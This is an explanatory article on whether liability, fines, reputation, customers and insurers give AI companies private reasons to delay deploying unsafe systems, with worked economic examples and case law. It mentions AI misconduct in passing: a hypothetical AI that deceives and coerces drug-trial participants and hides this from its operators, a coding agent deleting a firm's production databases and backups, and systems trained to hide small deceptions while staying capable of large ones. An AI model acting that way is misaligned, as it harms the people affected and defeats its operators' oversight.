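# Does self-interest slow the deployment of unsafe AI without a global agreement?

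## What is the argument, and when does it pay a single actor to wait?

Debates about slowing down artificial intelligence (AI) usually focus on whether governments or companies could agree to do it. Another argument starts from self-interest. An AI system that fails badly can cost the company that deployed it more than the system would have earned, so a company that expects this has its own reasons to hold the system back. If enough companies and states reason this way, AI will arrive later, or spread less widely, than the technology allows, even without an agreement.

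Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), both at the institute Epoch AI, make the argument in a few paragraphs of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a long review of whether AI that can stand in for most human labour would speed up economic growth about tenfold. One reason it might not is the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend and to avoid harmful behaviour. If alignment proves hard enough, they argue, no company or other private actor may stand to gain from deploying such systems widely, however impressive the systems look in the laboratory.

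They also describe milder forms of restraint, in which the system stays in use but people still do part of the work. A language model that invents references needs a person to check its work wherever facts matter. People who worry about an AI system acting on its own may build it to make fewer decisions itself, and the work then moves only as fast as people can make the remaining decisions.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that rules could slow AI, particularly while training needs large and visible computing facilities. But they think that rules strong enough to matter would generally need lasting global coordination, meaning an agreement among the main states or companies to limit AI. Governments would have strong reasons to allow AI, because its economic value is enormous and better AI may bring military advantage. Enforcement would also get harder every year as better software and cheaper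 chips put powerful systems within reach of smaller developers. They compare this to nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation. They also note that England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans from the 1780s onward and the government had abandoned them by the 1840s.

An agreement restrains people who would gain by breaking it, so someone has to inspect them and punish violations. A company that holds back because deployment would lose it money needs no inspector. Economists call a set of choices an equilibrium when no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. If holding back is each company's best choice given what the others do, restraint is an equilibrium and can last without a treaty.

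Erdil and Besiroglu judged it "unlikely" that either regulation or alignment problems would block explosive growth, which they define as world output growing 30% a year. This is a very demanding test of a slowdown, because self-interest could delay AI by several years without contradicting their judgment.

The argument makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first, that danger makes deployment bad for the company itself, is close to common sense. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without working brakes, for which people would not pay much. The second, that the danger still restrains a company that has rivals, is much less obvious. Each firm may reason that a competitor will press ahead if it slows down, an obstacle that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes as its starting point, and in the race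 that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models, the option to wait ends up worth little. The third is that the delay is long enough to matter. A company can have excellent private reasons to postpone a launch by three weeks, but three weeks will not change much for the world. A cancelled product launch, for example, supports only the first claim.

### Private harm, social harm and what counts as deployment

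Firms and households often make decisions that affect people who have no part in the transaction. Helbling (2010), in the International Monetary Fund's introduction *What Are Externalities?*, calls these effects "externalities" when they are large and prices do not capture them. The San Francisco Fed's *What is the difference between private and social costs* (2002) defines an external cost as the total cost to society minus the private cost.

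The same subtraction applies to AI. Social harm is all the damage from a system, whoever bears it. Private harm is the part that falls on the actor who decides to deploy, and the externality is the rest. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the externality with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars whose brakes might fail. A driver who fears for his own safety can buy another make, and Volkswagen loses the sale. A pedestrian whom the car might hit isn't a customer, so he has no purchase to withhold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar example for AI. When somebody uses a system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

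Only private harm, meaning harm to the system's owner, matters in the self-interest argument. A system could threaten enormous damage and barely affect its owner's calculation if nearly all of that damage fell on strangers. The owner's share depends on courts, customers and much else, and the arithmetic below takes it as given.

Development means building a system, and deployment means putting it to real use, either by selling it or by using it inside the company that built it. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote about deployment. A company can keep one model off the market while it trains a stronger one, so the reasons not to sell the first discourage training the second only indirectly, by making the company doubt that it will ever be able to sell that one either.

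Deploying a model and training a stronger one also carry different dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how fast a leading AI company should advance. It splits the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per month given that none has happened yet, into two parts. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. "Step hazard" comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the company advances, regardless of speed. A company that withholds a product but keeps training avoids some of the state hazard, though less if its own staff use the model every day. It still faces the full step hazard.

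### The decision of one actor without rivals

Take a company that has a finished system and no competitors. It can deploy now or after a delay. The delay costs *c*, in lost revenue and extra testing, and cuts the chance of a serious failure from *p*0 to *p*1. A failure costs the company *L*, its private harm. If a working deployment is worth *B*, deploying now has an expected value of *B* − *p*0*L*, and deploying later has an expected value of *B* − *c* − *p*1*L*. The *B* drops out of the comparison, and the company does better to wait if

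(*p*0 − *p*1) × *L* > *c*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that delay costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%, and that a failure would do $200 billion of damage in all. The company then waits only if *L* is above $50 billion, because 4% of $50 billion is $2 billion.

| Who bears the loss | Loss from a failure | Expected loss that delay avoids | Cost of delay | Better choice |
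|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bearing 30% of the harm | 60 | 2.4 | 2 | Wait |
| Company bearing 10% of the harm | 20 | 0.8 | 2 | Deploy now |
| Society as a whole | 200 | 8 | 2 | Wait |

The company that bears 10% deploys at once, although society would gain 8 from a delay costing 2. The technology is the same in the first two rows. The tipping point is a share of 25%, and a company below it can fully understand the danger and still deploy.

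A company can gain by delaying a system even if it expects to profit from deploying it now. If *B* is 10, for example, a company that bears 30% of the harm expects to gain 7 by deploying now and 7.4 by waiting. The argument therefore applies to more than systems too dangerous to sell at all.

The table makes delay look better than it is, because it counts only the company's loss of 2 and customers also lose something when a useful product comes late. In a scenario Gan builds on other forecasters' judgments, customers lose at least about 4% of the value they would have had from AI services over five years under the policies he describes as "learn-then-replay" (do the safety research first, then develop at the old pace). In the illustration, society still benefits from delay as long as customers lose less than 6. If they lose more than that, society is better off when the company doesn't wait.

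Real companies also choose how long to wait, and one that does wait may still deploy sooner than is best for society. Suppose each month of delay costs 0.3 and safety work halves the risk every three months. Seven months of delay then cost about 2 and bring the risk from 5% to 1%, as before. The company should stop waiting once the next month's fall in risk, multiplied by its own loss, is worth less than 0.3. With a loss of 60, it stops after a little under four months, at a risk of about 2%. The best delay for society, which counts the full 200 of damage, is about nine months. A company with a loss of 20 never starts waiting. Slower safety research widens the gap between the company's choice and the best delay for society. If the risk halves only every six months, the company that would lose 60 waits little more than one month, while the best delay for society grows to almost a year.

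Deployment is seldom all or nothing, and breadth is a margin of its own. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a single firm, again without rivals, that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. More capable AI earns more. Choi assumes that it also comes with wider access to data and more authority to act, because the firm's internal controls lag behind, and that a break-in therefore does more damage. Write θ for capability, λ for the severity of losses, μ for how ready the organisation is to use AI, α for the breadth of deployment and *d* for security spending. The firm's profit is

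(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*.

Choosing *d* and α to make this as large as possible gives a breadth of θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), provided that λθ is above 1 and the result is positive. Breadth then falls as capability rises, as long as θ is smaller than λ. With λ at 9 and μ at 10, the best breadth drops from 6 at a capability of 1 to 3 at a capability of 4 and 2 at a capability of 9, then rises again. A firm can therefore have purely private reasons to deploy better AI less broadly. This result depends on the assumption about access, and it doesn't apply to a firm that can give a capable system only the access each task requires. Choi concedes that surveys showing lax controls are consistent with his assumption but don't establish it. Where a break-in also hurts outsiders, the best breadth for society is lower than the best breadth for the firm.

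### When waiting is worth more, and when it is worth nothing

Waiting is worth more when a company cannot reverse its decision. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that firms cannot recover most investment spending but can usually postpone it and use the time to gather information. A firm that commits early loses that chance. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to businesses adopting AI and draws the standard conclusion that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before it commits.

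With AI, the harm is often irreversible, as well as the spending. If a company can withdraw a system at the first sign of trouble, *L* covers only the damage done by then. If it cannot, because customers have rebuilt their work around the system or other people have copies, *L* also covers all the damage that follows.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this choice for a whole economy adopting a powerful new technology. A disaster may or may not be coming. If it comes, each sector already using the technology will be unable to stop using it with probability η. The expected loss from adopting is proportional to η, so when η is zero, a sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old. When η is above zero, gradual adoption is better, even for a risk-neutral planner, because each month without a disaster makes it less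 likely that one is coming. If damages are large and grow with the technology's power, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, since a short delay gives up little of the long stream of benefits. These results describe what is best for society. Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt too fast, for the reason shown in the table above.

Their planner learns simply because time passes. Suppose that a system has a 5% chance of hiding a dangerous fault and that some months of testing would expose such a fault four times out of five. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%, which is one way of arriving at the numbers in the illustration. (If they do find the fault and the company has to shelve the system for good, it also gives up the revenue, so the loss that testing avoids is *L* minus *B*.)

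Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the premise. He considers harms that come to light only in real use, so a planner who waits learns nothing. Suppose a system provides a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 15% chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 10 per period. The second period is discounted by 10%. Deployment loses 0.5 on average in the first period but reveals whether the system is harmful. If the planner can withdraw a harmful system, the expected gain in the second period is 0.77 after discounting, which makes deployment worthwhile overall. If the planner cannot withdraw it, full deployment loses 0.95 on average over the two periods, and the best choice in Gans's model is not to start. Gans models a choice made for society, but the same arithmetic applies to a company that counts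 only its own gains and losses.

Both kinds of learning occur. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both in their model in *Technology Speed Limits*, and they note that some side effects of a technology may appear only after enough time has passed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares full deployment with waiting and with a small pilot. A firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, while a pilot lets it find out at limited cost. Much self-interested caution should therefore take the form of staged release. However, while a pilot limits the damage from a faulty billing system, it offers much less protection against a failure that can spread beyond the pilot.

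The argument requires *p*1 to be lower than *p*0. If a delay doesn't reduce the risk, the left side of the inequality is zero, and no loss, however large, justifies waiting. The company then chooses between deploying now and never deploying. It deploys now if *B* is greater than *p*0*L*, and never deploys if *B* is smaller.

Whether extra time lowers the risk depends mostly on how people use it. The central unknown in Gan's model is how quickly safety research reduces the hazard, which he notes nobody has measured. In his scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months, a figure fitted to the judgments of one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. By his estimate, a company that slows development without doing such research ends up worse off, because spreading the same advances over more months leaves the step hazard unchanged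 and gives the models already in use more time to go wrong.

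## How much of the harm from an unsafe AI falls on the company that deploys it?

In the worked example, a failure did $200 billion of damage, and the company gained by waiting only if its own loss, *L*, exceeded $50 billion. Some of the damage may hit the company's own systems. The rest becomes a loss to the company only if others impose it: injured people who sue, regulators who fine the company or shut it out of a market, customers and investors who leave, or legislators who tighten the rules for the whole industry.

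According to Askell and colleagues, a company in an ordinary industry has good reason to make its products safe if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Liability law and regulation can add to this incentive where buyers lack information or the harm falls on other people. Askell and colleagues think all of these incentives are weaker for AI companies, because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, regulators struggle to measure it, and even the developers do not fully understand their own neural networks.

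A company that underestimates the risk can lose its incentive to delay, even if it would bear all of the harm. Suppose a failure would cost the company the full $200 billion, and it believes the chance of failure is 1% when it is actually 5%. If it expects delay to cut that chance by four-fifths, as in the example, it expects waiting to save $1.6 billion and cost $2 billion, so it deploys.

### Damage to the company's own systems and staff

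A company whose AI agent deletes its records or leaks its code is harmed immediately, whether or not a court or regulator acts. This incentive for caution is strongest when a developer uses a new system inside its own business, because any fault then harms the developer first. Once it sells the system, much of the same damage falls on customers, and the developer shares in it only to the extent that they claim refunds, sue or switch to another supplier.

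Internal use can also hurt outsiders, for example if an agent attacks another company's network. Product liability, the law on defective goods, would not apply because the developer sold nothing. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that general negligence law would still apply to the developer.

A company can hardly overlook damage to its own business, but that damage has a low limit. A fault that can wreck the developer's own systems once can harm thousands of customers and the people around them if it is in a product.

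### Lawsuits

Tort law lets people claim damages for wrongful injuries. According to Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. The claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Product liability would sometimes be stricter, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

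Lawsuits don't make developers pay for all the harm their AI causes. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no claim against the developer. Other harm is too diffuse for anyone to sue over, such as the loss of trust in online sources that Askell and colleagues mention. Even a claimant with a good case has to pay to find out what the developer did wrong, which lowers the settlement she can expect.

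The leading American case over a death linked to a chatbot ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, allegedly with encouragement from a Character.AI chatbot. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court closed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several such suits, with no admission of liability in the filings. The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the families' harm they paid for.

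Ramakrishnan also lists ten suits against OpenAI from the second half of 2025, most of them over suicides. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google launched a rival model. If courts come to accept such claims, rushing a launch will become expensive, because cutting safety tests short will count as a failure to take care.

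Social media lawsuits hint at how much a company might have to pay. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in first California state-level test case* reports that in March 2026 a jury awarded $6 million to a woman over her compulsive use of social media as a child. Both companies said they would appeal. Thousands of similar suits are pending, and Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* put the potential exposure at several billion dollars. If 2,000 claimants each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion. That would be a serious loss for almost any company, but it is less than a quarter of the loss that would persuade the company in the example to wait.

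Legislators can make such claims easier. California now lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots for certain injuries, and it bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### Fines and closed markets

In the European Union, the maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose AI model is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined at most 600 million euros.

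How much such a fine affects the company's decision depends on what triggers it. If the company in the example expects to pay 0.6 billion only when its system fails, waiting saves it 4% of that, or 0.024 billion, which is tiny compared with the 2 billion cost of delay. A fine for deploying before the required safety work is complete matters much more, because the company can expect it even if nothing goes wrong, but it is still less than a third of the cost of delay. Losing the market may be worse than a fine. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that earns a quarter of its 20 billion in Europe would lose 5 billion a year if it had to withdraw its model there.

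California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The California and New York laws require these companies to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They cover dangers such as a model carrying out a large cyberattack or doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are too small to delay a product worth billions. The laws may have more effect through the courts, since a developer that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it gives people who sue it good evidence of negligence.

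None of these laws depends on a global agreement. A company from any country that wants to sell its model in Europe has to consider the European fine, which grows with its sales everywhere because it is a share of worldwide turnover. A law in one place can therefore raise *L* for companies in many places, and each may then delay deployment out of self-interest. But a company can also hold a model back in Europe and sell it elsewhere, in which case the law delays deployment only in Europe. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so governments may compete to attract them with lighter rules.

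### Reputation and share prices

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) is the best-known evidence that the market itself punishes companies for unsafe products. It uses an event study to examine recalls of drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. An event study compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price that movements in the wider stock market would predict. The difference is investors' estimate of what the announcement will cost the company.

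Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that when companies recalled faulty products, their shareholders lost about twelve times what the companies spent on repairing or destroying them. Later economists interpret the excess as damage to reputation. Competitors' shares fell as well.

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly disputed the result for cars in 1988. They re-examined the recalls, corrected what they saw as faults in the data and method, and found little evidence that the announcements significantly lowered share prices. Barber and Darrough looked at car makers again in 1996 and did find a significant fall. Investors evidently punish some recalls, but a multiplier of twelve is too uncertain to apply to AI. A car recall also differs from an AI disaster because the maker usually knows what is wrong and can fix it.

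Unlike the other channels, reputation can make a company lose more from a small, well-publicised failure than society as a whole does. If frightened customers switch to a rival's equally good product, the company loses the sale but society loses very little. The company may therefore be more cautious about such failures than society would want. In a large disaster, the company loses less than society does.

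Lawsuits also deter companies by hurting their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites research in which the bad publicity from litigation deterred companies more than the damages did. Negligence suits are especially likely to produce bad publicity because the claimant has to uncover the company's internal warnings and show that managers ignored them.

### Cruise, Waymo and the rules after an accident

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, shows how much a company can lose from one accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide,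 its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Nearly all of this loss came from the suspension and the loss of confidence, and only a tiny part came from formal penalties. The federal road safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports of the crash, and the company agreed to pay $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. However, unsafe AI was not the only cause of the loss. The California regulator accused Cruise of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, so some of the loss came from concealment as well as from the accident. General Motors also gave the cost of expanding the service and growing competition as reasons for its withdrawal.

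Much of that competition came from Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo kept its service running, and in March 2024 another California regulator allowed it to expand to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. In June it opened its San Francisco service to everyone. Its reported paid trips rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 150,000 in October. The self-interest argument depends on accidents doing serious harm to the company that causes them, and this one was ruinous. But it did not hold back the company's main rival, and the number of robotaxi trips kept rising.

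Regulators could respond to an accident by tightening the rules for every AI company. Nuclear power is the usual example of how far such rules can go. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that American safety regulations, which became stricter after a 1974 law, have almost entirely stifled nuclear energy. An AI company that fears similar treatment has a reason to avoid causing an accident, but it would bear only part of the loss from new rules. If five companies of equal size shared that loss equally, the one that caused the accident would bear a fifth of it and its competitors would bear the rest. The fear of regulation therefore gives a single company less reason to be careful than it gives the industry as a whole.

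### A company cannot lose more than it owns

A company cannot pay more in lawsuits and fines than it is worth. In the example, a company liable for 60 waited because delay saved it 2.4 and cost 2. If the company is worth only 40, delay saves it just 0.04 × 40 = 1.6, which is less than the cost of 2, so it deploys.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Somebody with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for may therefore take too little care, and may also do things it should not do at all. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it stands to lose only the $100 million. This limit on what a company can lose also weakens its motive to buy insurance, since much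 of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

The company's share of the damage therefore shrinks as the disaster grows. A company worth 40 can bear at most 20% of a loss of 200, and at most 2% of a loss of 2,000. In the example, a company worth less than 50 never waits, however bad the failure would be. Very valuable companies can lose more, but Ramakrishnan expects that the worst misuse of AI could bankrupt even the richest developers. A company can also reduce the most it can lose by putting a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

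In Ramakrishnan's illustration, a developer with assets of $5 billion chooses between three safety programmes, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. The table shows the totals from his figures, assuming strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was.

| Safety programme | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected loss to the developer ($ million) | Cost plus expected loss to society ($ million) |
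|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The developer does best with the basic programme, while society does best with the comprehensive one. Liability leads the developer to pay for the basic programme when it would otherwise pay for none, but this only reduces the risk to 1%, ten times the risk that society would choose.

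Shavell showed that negligence preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability does under these conditions. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care is not liable at all. In the running example, suppose a court would accept the delay and the extra testing as reasonable care. Waiting then removes the whole 5% chance of having to pay, while strict liability would leave a 1% chance. Any company worth more than 40 would wait, whereas under strict liability only those worth more than 50 would.

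This depends on whether a court would ever treat the decision to deploy as negligent. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer academic work, Weil argues that it would not, because current law does not count refraining from building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find a developer negligent for releasing a model that nobody could have made acceptably safe. If Weil is right, existing law gives companies a reason to deploy AI more carefully but little reason not to deploy it.

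### Damages for near misses

The choice between liability rules doesn't matter if a disaster is large enough. Damages come years after the event and require a working court, a claimant, and a defendant with money. A disaster that killed most people or ended the legal system would leave none of these. The threat of a lawsuit would then add nothing to *L*, although the company's owners and staff would suffer the disaster like everyone else. This is a serious gap because Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that no company could pay for.

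His solution is to make companies pay earlier. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, for the catastrophe the company risked. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

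The award would be about 200 times the victims' losses, and American law makes such an award hard to win. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove against an AI developer, and judges are wary of awards many times larger than the actual harm. Weil thinks that state courts have the power to change these doctrines but that legislation is more likely to do so.

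The 0.2% figure is another weak point, since nobody knows how to measure such a risk. Weil accepts this but replies that every policy on AI risk needs some estimate of it, and that a jury that has seen how a particular system failed can estimate it better than a regulator who must decide beforehand. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a tenfold error in a licensing decision may delay a product, while the same error in court turns a $2 billion award into $20 billion.

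Weil concedes that the scheme does little if near misses are rare. Suppose only one in ten deployments like the drug trial leads to a near miss that reaches court. The developer then expects to pay $0.2 billion for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but $20 billion might exceed what the company is worth, which would again limit what it pays.

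Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without removing the danger behind them. A developer could train its system to avoid the small, visible deceptions that lead to lawsuits while leaving it capable of a large one. Weil recognises this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the measures that prevent the small harm would also tend to prevent the catastrophe. The court would have to estimate that extent, which is another difficult judgement.

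Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection, which applies to liability in general, is that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from studying the risks and publishing what they find. A developer that investigates how its models might cause a disaster creates documents that claimants can later use against it, and publishing the findings makes the claimants' work easier. A rule that penalizes developers for looking for faults may raise *L* but also make waiting less useful, because delay without safety work does little to lower the risk. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts should check developers' safety work before a disaster can happen.

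Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about how liability should account for AI's benefits. Weil favours strict liability as well as the new punitive damages. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful abilities, because they would pay for all the harm those abilities do but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would compensate them with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't solve the problem, because a developer that must pay whenever somebody misuses a piece of code still has good reason to refuse to write it, even for the many users who would do no harm with it. Strict liability would therefore slow AI more, but it would also hold back AI that society is better off having.

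The earlier article *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) raised the worry that courts may develop the law too slowly for AI and that some developers will press ahead regardless. To address this, Weil proposes legislation that sets the rules in advance and requires developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase.

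One country could pass such a law alone, and it would bind any developer with substantial assets or sales there. Weil admits that it would not reach a developer that keeps both elsewhere. A treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, enforced one another's judgments would partly solve this problem, but he doubts that it is feasible.

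## Do customers and insurers hold back AI they do not trust?

Customers can restrain a developer without going to court, because a system that few firms dare to use earns little. Customers also gain less from speed than the developer does. The first company to sell a powerful AI system may win an enormous market, while a hospital that buys a tool for reading scans gets them read more cheaply and can have the same benefit if it waits a year.

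### Why a buyer may be more cautious than the developer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool would save a hospital $2 million a year but has a 5% yearly chance of causing an error that costs the hospital $50 million. The expected loss is $2.5 million a year, so the hospital does better without the tool. If a year of use in other hospitals exposes the worst faults and lowers the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $0.5 million and the hospital should buy the tool. The hospital loses nothing by waiting, because the tool was not worth using in the first year, and other hospitals bear the losses from the early errors. But some hospital still has to use the tool first, since some faults appear only in real use, as Gans pointed out.

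Buyers can suffer badly when AI fails. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the most recent surviving copy was three months old.

Contracts leave most such losses with the buyer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Under such terms, a customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million can recover at most $1 million. The main exception is intellectual property, where developers protect their customers against claims.

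These terms reduce the developer's private harm, but a customer who understands the risk will pay less for the product or refuse to buy it, so the developer loses revenue before anything goes wrong. This pressure is weaker when buyers have few alternatives. CSIS reports that large firms often accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models.

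### Does safety slow adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that self-interest slows the deployment of unsafe AI and will continue to. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Developers have to turn new methods into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work to use them. Safety concerns slow both steps where errors have serious consequences.

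Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They say safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they may be used.

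One example is a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis that a doctor had already made.

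The example supports the claim that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. It is weaker evidence that buyers hold back, since hospitals were using the tool when it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, often enforce the slow pace, so some of the delay comes from national law. But they expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be worth using.

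The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. A doctor can start using a chatbot immediately, even though a hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

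Employees who use chatbots against company policy are a serious problem for the argument that buyers hold back AI they do not trust. Such an employee saves her own time, while her employer bears much of the loss if the answer is wrong. A hospital's caution doesn't help if its staff decide for themselves whether to use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that counting users exaggerates how much people rely on AI, because most tasks are mundane even in professions where mistakes are dangerous. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use sensible, because an unreliable system can still catch a doctor's mistakes. They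 think malpractice liability and professional rules will stop most doctors from handing their decisions over to AI.

The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to show how many doctors rely on chatbots, and the two sides are also measuring different things. The economy changes when most people change how they work, so the cautious majority affects growth, but a serious accident may need only one careless user. Caution among buyers can therefore reduce the number of accidents without delaying the first one much.

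### Insurers and the loss of cover

Insurance can make a firm less careful about the AI it buys, because a fully insured firm loses little when that AI fails. If the insurer excludes AI from the policy, the firm bears the loss itself. Insurers can also make precautions a condition of cover. American fire insurers founded the body that still writes many of the country's fire safety codes.

Most business insurance policies in force in 2026 do not mention AI, so they probably cover it. Insurers started to add AI exclusions in 2025. W.R. Berkley introduced what National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* described as the first "absolute" AI exclusion, for policies that protect company directors and professionals against lawsuits. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm might lose its cover just because a claimant alleges that AI was used.

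ISO, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, produced three exclusions for generative AI, which are described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The second removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third removes cover for injury and damage arising from a firm's products or finished work. CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information.

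Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't oblige it to. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase, but the company has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the new wording until policies came up for renewal. An insurer that excludes AI may also lose customers to one that covers it. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that firms can avoid the exclusions fairly easily while the exclusions are not yet standard.

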